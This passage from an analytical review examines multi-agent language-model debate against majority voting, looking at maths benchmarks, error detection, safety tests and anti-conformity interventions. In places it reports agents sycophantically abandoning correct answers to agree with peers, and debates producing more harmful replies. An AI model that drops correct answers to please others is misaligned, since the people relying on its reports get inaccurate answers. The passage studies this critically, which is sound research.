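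The vote scored 5.7 to 32.3 points below what the group would have scored by always picking the best available answer. *The Cost of Consensus* calls this difference the oracle gap and treats it as a sign that conformity makes groups discard right answers, but the gap was often larger when agents couldn't conform. On GSM-Hard, it was 9.3 points for Qwen agents that reconsidered alone and 5.7 for those that debated, and for Llama agents it was 13.7 and 9.3. When agents converge, the gap can shrink either because the vote improves or because the last agent with the right answer abandons it.

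A checker can pick the right answer only if at least one agent in the group has it, so the share of such groups shows what a checker loses better than the vote does. For Qwen, this share was 70.3% after agents reconsidered alone and 64.5% after debate. For Llama, it was 54.7% and 48.7%. Debate therefore lowered the most a checker could achieve by about six points for each model, while the votes differed by only about two, so losing correct minorities matters more for a checker than for a vote.

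After debate, Qwen's agreement with the most common peer answer was 73.4% on GSM-Hard and 85.5% on MMLU-Hard. The paper describes this as agents abandoning their own reasoning, but these percentages can't be the share of all agents that changed their answer. On MMLU-Hard, about 60% of agents were right, and only 12.9% of those became wrong in the exchange, so many of the agents that matched the most common answer must already have held it.

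In a more telling control, agents read solutions to unrelated problems. Qwen's vote on GSM-Hard then scored 63.2%, against 58.8% after reading solutions to the actual problem. The unrelated solutions were soundly reasoned and may have shown useful methods, but they couldn't lead a group to agree on a wrong answer to the actual problem. A single Qwen agent with ten times the usual reply length also did about as well as a full debate, or better, using a fraction of the tokens.

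### Hard maths problems

The case for debate is stronger when a right answer is rare but easy to recognise, because a vote tends to lose it, while an agent that reads it may see that it is right. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* by giving each method up to 16 answers per problem. They used MATH500 and the much harder AIME, a competition for strong American school students. The table shows the best of three debate formats, with two, four or eight agents.

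| Model | MATH500, vote | MATH500, debate | AIME, vote | AIME, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.1% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 80.2% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1% | 82.3% | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 78.8% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 79.2% | 16.7% | 13.3% |

Debate did better on AIME with the three smallest models, and voting did better with the others. This fits the idea that debate helps when problems are hard for the model, but the evidence is weak. The AIME set has only 60 problems, so each gain is about one more solved problem. The comparison also favours debate because it uses debate's best result from three formats.

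When exactly one of four Qwen2.5-3B agents began a maths debate with the right answer, the group ended up right 64% of the time. A plain vote could have got such a question right only if the other three agents all gave different answers and the four-way tie was broken in favour of the right one. Three wrong agents often do give three different answers to a maths problem, however, and the 64% figure doesn't separate those groups from ones in which the wrong agents agreed.

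In the same study, agents that refined their own answers rarely changed them, which suggests that the peers' solutions mattered. A vote over 16 answers still did as well as debate on MATH500 overall. With more answers, a right answer that appeared only once can appear again and win the vote, provided the model reaches it more often than any particular wrong one. Wu and colleagues found large gains on logic puzzles, which may be another case where solutions are hard to find and easy to check, but they did not compare debate with a larger vote.

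Yang and colleagues combined Qwen2.5-7B with weaker models on the maths benchmark MATH500, and the groups usually scored below Qwen alone. The weaker models seldom solved problems that Qwen had missed, so they had few correct answers to add.

### Finding mistakes in another model's work

Chen and colleagues make the broadest defence of debate, arguing that its failures come from what the agents are told to do. Agents that must win an argument invent evidence and overstate their confidence, while agents that seek consensus drop disagreements that might have revealed the truth. In their alternative, ColMAD, two agents each supply evidence the other has missed, and a judge then decides. A script checks that each quotation appears in the source.

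They tested these methods on RealMistake, a benchmark in which agents have to decide whether a reply from GPT-4 contains a mistake. Different models tend to overlook different mistakes, so each agent may have something to offer. The score is

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged replies that contain a mistake and recall is the share of mistaken replies that the agents flag. F2 gives more weight to recall. The table shows averages over three tasks. Consensus debate is close to the method of Du and colleagues, and the first model in each pair also serves as the judge where a method needs one.

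| Pair | Better agent alone | Vote | Consensus debate | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 82.2 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Small | 82.2 | 70.1 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small | 81.7 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

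ColMAD beat the vote with all six pairs of agents, and ordinary consensus debate beat it with five. But a vote between two agents is a weak baseline for a yes-or-no question, because the vote is tied whenever they disagree. An arbitrary rule then decides the cases that debate is meant to settle.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran a larger vote by sampling both agents repeatedly. Its F2 score levelled off at about 82, below ColMAD's. ColMAD's lead may be smaller than it appears in the table, because those results come from single runs at a temperature of zero. Over ten runs at a temperature of 1, ColMAD averaged 83.5 with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, and consensus debate averaged 82.1.

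An agent can also raise its F2 score by flagging too many replies. If 56% of the replies contained mistakes, an agent that flagged every reply would score 86, about as high as the best result in the table. The F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, is harder to raise this way. ColMAD still beat the two-agent vote on F1 with all six pairs, by 1.2 to 7.1 points.

Results depended heavily on whether the two agents were similarly capable. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B did better together than either did alone. When GPT-4o-mini worked with the much weaker Mistral-Small, consensus debate scored seven points below GPT-4o-mini alone, and ColMAD scored three points below. Chen and colleagues report that in consensus debates a strong agent would abandon its correct judgement to agree with a weaker agent.

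The ColMAD paper also offers a proof that collaborative debate is at least as good as the other two kinds. The proof assumes that collaborating agents aim to give the judge as much information about the right answer as they can. Prompting agents to do this doesn't guarantee that they will, so the evidence for ColMAD comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

### Refusing harmful requests

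Safety tests, which measure how often agents give harmful replies, show another possible benefit of mixing models. Free-text replies can't be counted like multiple-choice answers, so Yang and colleagues compared debate with a single reply and with an agent that refined its own reply, rather than with a plain vote.

When the agents were copies of one model, debate produced more harmful replies than a single attempt for every Qwen2.5 model tested except the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Groups of different models usually became about as safe as their safest member, but the pairing of Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B became safer than either model.

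Chen and colleagues tested consensus debate with the same pair and got a different result. With eight calls to the models, 23.2% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 15.3% for Llama alone and 31.7% for Qwen alone. With ColMAD, the rate was 0.3%. The two studies used the same harmful prompts, so mixing models doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make ordinary debate safer.

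## What happens when agents are stopped from giving way

Researchers have tried to make debates more accurate by stopping correct agents from giving way to their peers. Their methods range from freezing correct answers to training a program that chooses which replies each agent reads. But a correct minority has already lost the round 0 vote, so an intervention could keep every member of such minorities from switching to a wrong answer without improving any verdict.

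### Locking in right answers

Choi and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the five Qwen2.5-7B agents from their comparison of debate with voting. Once an agent answered correctly, the researchers locked its reply for the rest of the debate, while agents with wrong answers kept revising. On Formal Logic, accuracy after five rounds was 50.0% with ordinary debate and 68.3% with locking, a difference of 23 questions out of 126.

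Nobody could use this method in practice, because it needs the answer key. Choi and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what debate could gain by favouring right answers. The result probably overstates the damage that giving way does, because locking also makes lucky guesses permanent. An agent that ignores its peers and has a 40% chance of being right each time it answers has a 95% chance (1 − 0.6⁶) of being right at least once in six attempts, and locking would keep that right answer. The other agents also see the locked replies in every later round, so they have more chances to be persuaded by them. Applying the same locking to agents that reconsider alone would show how much of the 18-point gain comes from repeated attempts.

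Even with locking, the group got 40 of the 126 questions wrong after five rounds. No locked answer could disappear, so on those questions too few agents had found the right answer to win the vote, and stopping agents from giving way can't fix that.

### Protecting the majority

Choi and colleagues also tested two rules that use the majority's answer in place of the answer key. Under the Conformist rule, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. Under the Follower rule, an agent adopts the previous round's majority answer with 30% probability, and otherwise answers afresh. The table gives accuracy after five rounds, with every agent reading all the others' replies.

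| Task | Ordinary debate | Conformist | Follower | Locking | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetics | 67.0% | 89.0% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| GSM8K | 83.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 96.7% | 94.0% |
| Professional Medicine | 80.5% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 89.0% | 79.4% |
| Formal Logic | 50.0% | 50.8% | 54.0% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| HellaSwag | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 80.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 84.3% | 85.0% | 85.3% | 89.3% | 83.0% |
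| HH-RLHF | 50.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 59.7% | 48.7% |
| Average | 70.8% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 82.9% | 76.9% |

Both rules beat ordinary debate on average, but at least 90% of each gain comes from Arithmetics and GSM8K, the two tasks on which ordinary debate did unusually badly. Neither rule reached the plain vote's average, however many rounds the debate ran.

The Conformist rule protects a right answer only when most agents already hold it. If three of five agents agree, all three keep their answer, so they remain the majority in every later round and the final verdict matches the round 0 vote. Debate can change the outcome only when no answer has an outright majority.

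For example, suppose five agents split three to two on 100 questions, and the majority is right on 70. An ordinary debate turns ten of the right majorities wrong and corrects four of the wrong ones. The debate scores 64%. The Conformist rule scores 70% because it prevents all ten losses, but it also prevents the four corrections, so none of the 30 correct minorities can win.

The Follower rule is worse for a correct minority because it makes those agents give way. If the majority stays wrong for five rounds, each of them has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of having to adopt the wrong answer at least once. The rule can still raise accuracy, because the majority is usually right on most of these tasks.

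The Arithmetics scores don't fit the rules as Choi and colleagues describe them. Neither locking nor the Conformist rule should let a correct majority disappear, yet locking scored 94% and the Conformist rule 89% on sums where a vote scored 99%. A correct answer that leads with only two votes can still lose if the agents with wrong answers agree on one of them, but that is unlikely to explain so many losses. The rules may have taken effect only after the first exchange, or the debates may have started from different answers. Either way, some of the gains over ordinary debate may come from recovering correct answers that a vote at round 0 would not have lost.

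### Offering a reward for right answers

If agents give way to please, telling them to aim only for correct answers might help. Wynn and colleagues tried this with the same three models and tasks as in their main experiment. They took the idea from political science, where paying people for correct answers to factual questions had reduced partisan bias. In the new prompt, they told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total.

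The prompt didn't significantly reduce harmful flips, no matter how many peers agreed with the agent. In many cases, agents that were right switched to wrong answers more often than they did without the prompt. Citing large differences between models and between tasks, Wynn and colleagues conclude that the prompt is not enough on its own and that sycophancy alone can't explain why debates fail.

The result counts against one version of the sycophancy explanation, that agents give way to please the user who recommends their peers' advice. The payoff prompt left out that recommendation and still didn't reduce harmful flips. But it still asked for an updated answer, which an agent could take as a hint to change.

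The experiment can't rule out sycophancy in general. The people in the political studies could earn real money, while the models only read about a payoff. If training has made a model defer to others, one sentence about its goal may not undo that. Wynn and colleagues would have needed a separate test of sycophancy to show that the prompt reduced it.

The payoff also gives an agent no new information about which answer is right. If the agent treats its peers' answers as independent evidence, a reward for accuracy can even be a reason to join the majority. The same result could therefore come from a persistent habit of pleasing others or from an attempt to find the right answer.

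### Asking agents to resist their peers

Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o agents more specific instructions to re-evaluate the question independently and not to change their answer merely because others had chosen a different one. An agent should switch only if it could identify a concrete reason why its first answer was wrong and the alternative was better. The agents saw their peers' answers without the reasoning.

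In the first test, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to choose the agents, starting with the 1,466 that had been right at round 0 and had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. A statistical model ranked these agents by how likely they were to adopt a wrong answer from a peer. The researchers gave the new prompt to the 294 agents most at risk, the 294 least at risk and 294 chosen at random.

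| Agents | Harmful flips, original prompt | Harmful flips, new prompt | Accuracy, original prompt | Accuracy, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most at risk | 52.7% | 39.1% | 42.5% | 57.1% |
| Random | 21.8% | 20.1% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| Least at risk | 7.1% | 6.8% | 89.1% | 91.8% |

Among the agents most at risk, the prompt cut harmful flips by 13.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 19.7), though 39% of these agents still gave way. So some of them gave way for reasons that an instruction could counteract. The effects in the other two groups were too small to distinguish from chance.

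Every agent in this test started with the right answer, so the test couldn't reveal any downside to stopping agents from giving way. An agent that never changed its answer would have scored 100%.

In the second test, Hao and colleagues selected cases without an answer key. They ranked all 5,200 cases on the disputed questions by how likely the agent was to adopt any peer's answer, using only information from round 0, such as how many peers agreed with the agent and the probability the model had assigned to its own answer. They then used the new prompt on the top fifth (1,040 cases). Compared with the original prompt, it led to about 15 fewer harmful adoptions of a peer's answer, 22 fewer beneficial ones and 57 fewer switches from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.5 to a gain of 2.0.

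The ranking was good at predicting which agents would follow a peer, placing an agent that did above one that didn't about 80% of the time. A similar model that Hao and colleagues trained to predict harmful adoption specifically reached only 66%. The agents' confidence barely distinguished right agents from wrong ones. At round 0, right agents rated their confidence at 99.5 out of 100 on average, and wrong agents at 97.2.

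Simple arithmetic shows why general resistance achieves so little. Suppose a prompt multiplies both the harmful rate h and the beneficial rate b by the same factor k, between 0 and 1. If p is again the share of agents that start out right, the change in mean accuracy becomes

k[(1 − p)b − ph].

The prompt shrinks the effect of debate without changing its direction, so it reduces the loss when debate lowers accuracy and the gain when debate raises it. At best, it returns agents in a harmful debate to their round 0 accuracy, which they had before debating. A prompt can make a harmful debate beneficial only if it lowers h by a larger proportion than b, which requires agents to have some way to tell when their peers are wrong.

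*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* reports that the available methods share a trade-off: agents that better resist wrong peers are less receptive to right ones. An experiment with only wrong peers can't detect this loss of receptivity, so if an intervention makes agents abandon correct answers less often in such an experiment, that is weak evidence that it would improve a real debate.

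By preventing agents from switching between wrong answers, the prompt may keep the wrong votes split and help a correct minority win. Hao and colleagues' accuracy figures may not reflect this benefit because they count individual agents.

### Overturning the majority after the debate

Another approach is to let the debate run and then decide whether to trust its vote. *Minority Sentinel* tested this on debates among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. After two rounds, 686 of 1,754 questions still had a two-to-one split, and the minority was right in 175 of those splits. Overturning some of these votes raises accuracy only if more than half of the reversals are right, because each wrong reversal cancels out a right one.

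The table compares several ways to choose which votes to overturn. The change in accuracy covers all 1,754 questions.

| Method | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Share right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 points |
| Logistic regression | 24 | 12 | 66.7% | +0.68 points |
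| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 points |

He attributes GPT-4o's failure to blind spots it shares with the debating models. But GPT-4o picked up some signal, since 70 of its 164 reversals were right, compared with about 42 expected by chance. It may have failed mainly because it overturned too many votes. The trained methods could require a high estimated probability before overturning a vote, while GPT-4o gave only a ruling. A version that overturned votes only in the clearest cases might have done better.

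Minority Sentinel uses 22 measurements from each debate. Ten describe how the agents behaved, such as how often they changed their answer and how many endorsements each side received. Four describe the pattern of votes. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which assesses the arguments without access to the correct answer, for example by scoring each side's reasoning from 1 to 5. A program that combines many small decision trees then estimates the probability that the minority is right. It was trained on debates with known answers, and every test used debates left out of its training.

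The behavioural measurements mattered most. They gave a gain of 1.25 points on their own, while removing the GPT-4o assessments lowered the full gain only from 1.71 to 1.43 points. The program relied most heavily on how many endorsements the majority and minority received. The way a debate unfolds can therefore still contain evidence about which side is right, even when another language model can't judge the arguments well enough to use it.

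The size of the gain is less certain. The program overturned a vote only when its estimate exceeded a threshold, and He chose a separate threshold for each of the six benchmarks using the same predictions that produced the final scores. A very high threshold overturns almost nothing, so choosing the best one afterwards makes a loss on any benchmark unlikely, and gains on all six are therefore weak evidence. With the same threshold for every benchmark, the best gain was 1.08 points, though He also chose that threshold after seeing the results. The signal does seem real, because every threshold from 0.61 to 0.95 produced some gain.

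The benefit also varied by task. On GSM8K, all 11 reversals were correct and accuracy rose by eight points, perhaps because arithmetic errors are easy to expose. On CommonsenseQA, where the minority was right in 47% of the divided debates, the program made only five reversals, three of them correct.

Overall, it recovered 39 of the 175 right answers that the minority still held. It can't recover an answer that every agent has abandoned, and Shu found that close votes had almost vanished after one round. Splits may have been more common in He's debates because the agents ran on three different models and had different roles, with one agent instructed to resist conformity.

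### Choosing which peers an agent reads

An intervention during the debate could act before the right answer disappears. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, called DEAR. After each round, a script measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. A small trained program uses these measurements to choose which peers each agent will read, and another sets how much randomness the agent uses in its next reply. The language models stay unchanged. Both programs learn by trial and error from a reward based on whether the group's final answer was right, so the answer key is needed only for training.

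Wu, Song and colleagues define two rates to check whether DEAR makes agents less likely to abandon right answers while still letting them correct wrong ones. The harmful conformity rate is how often a right agent outvoted by a wrong majority switches to the majority's answer. The beneficial correction rate is how often a wrong agent outvoted by a right majority adopts the right answer. With three Qwen3-8B agents on GSM8K, the harmful conformity rate was 43.3% in ordinary debate and 12.5% with DEAR.

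Both percentages cover only right agents who were outvoted, and there can't have been many of them. A plain vote got 93% of the 400 GSM8K questions right, so only about 28 began with a wrong verdict. On each of those questions, at most one agent could have been right but outvoted, and on many there was probably none. With two exchanges per debate, there would be at most about 56 chances to give way, unless debate created many new wrong majorities. If there were 16 such chances under each method, the difference between 43.3% and 12.5% would amount to about five agents.

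The two methods also put agents in different situations. DEAR can hide the opposing majority from an agent with the correct answer, so that agent has nobody to give way to. After the first exchange, the two methods may leave different agents in the minority, so the later cases aren't matched.

The harmful rate on GSM8K fell sharply, but accuracy barely rose, as the first row of the next table shows. The 16-answer vote uses one agent's separate attempts at each question.

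| Task, with Qwen3-8B | Vote among three | Vote over 16 answers | Ordinary debate | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 94.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| GSM-Hard | 60.5% | 60.3% | 61.5% | 73.5% |
| MATH500 | 74.0% | 75.8% | 76.3% | 85.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 91.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 66.5% | 61.5% | 62.5% | 68.5% |
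| TruthfulQA | 74.0% | 70.5% | 68.8% | 80.8% |
| GPQA | 41.3% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 52.0% |

On GSM8K, DEAR got two more questions right than ordinary debate. Its gains elsewhere were much larger, up to 12 points on GSM-Hard and TruthfulQA, and it used about a third as many tokens. It also beat the 16-answer vote on six of the eight tasks, tied on one and lost on one.

Agents giving way less often can't fully explain these gains. DEAR beat the plain vote by 13 points on GSM-Hard, which could happen only if wrong agents found the right answer or stopped agreeing on the same wrong one. The second trained program may have helped by choosing better sampling settings. Running a plain vote with those settings would show how much of the gain depended on debate.

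With newer models, DEAR also raised average accuracy on three maths tasks compared with ordinary debate, from 49.3% to 62.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 51.1% to 58.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These tests used at most 100 questions per task. Wu, Song and colleagues compared DEAR only with other forms of debate, so the results don't show whether it would beat a plain vote with these models.

Without the program that selects peers, accuracy fell both when every agent read all its peers and when no agent read any. An agent that reads no peers can't give way to them, so if giving way were the only problem, cutting off all contact should have worked at least as well as DEAR.
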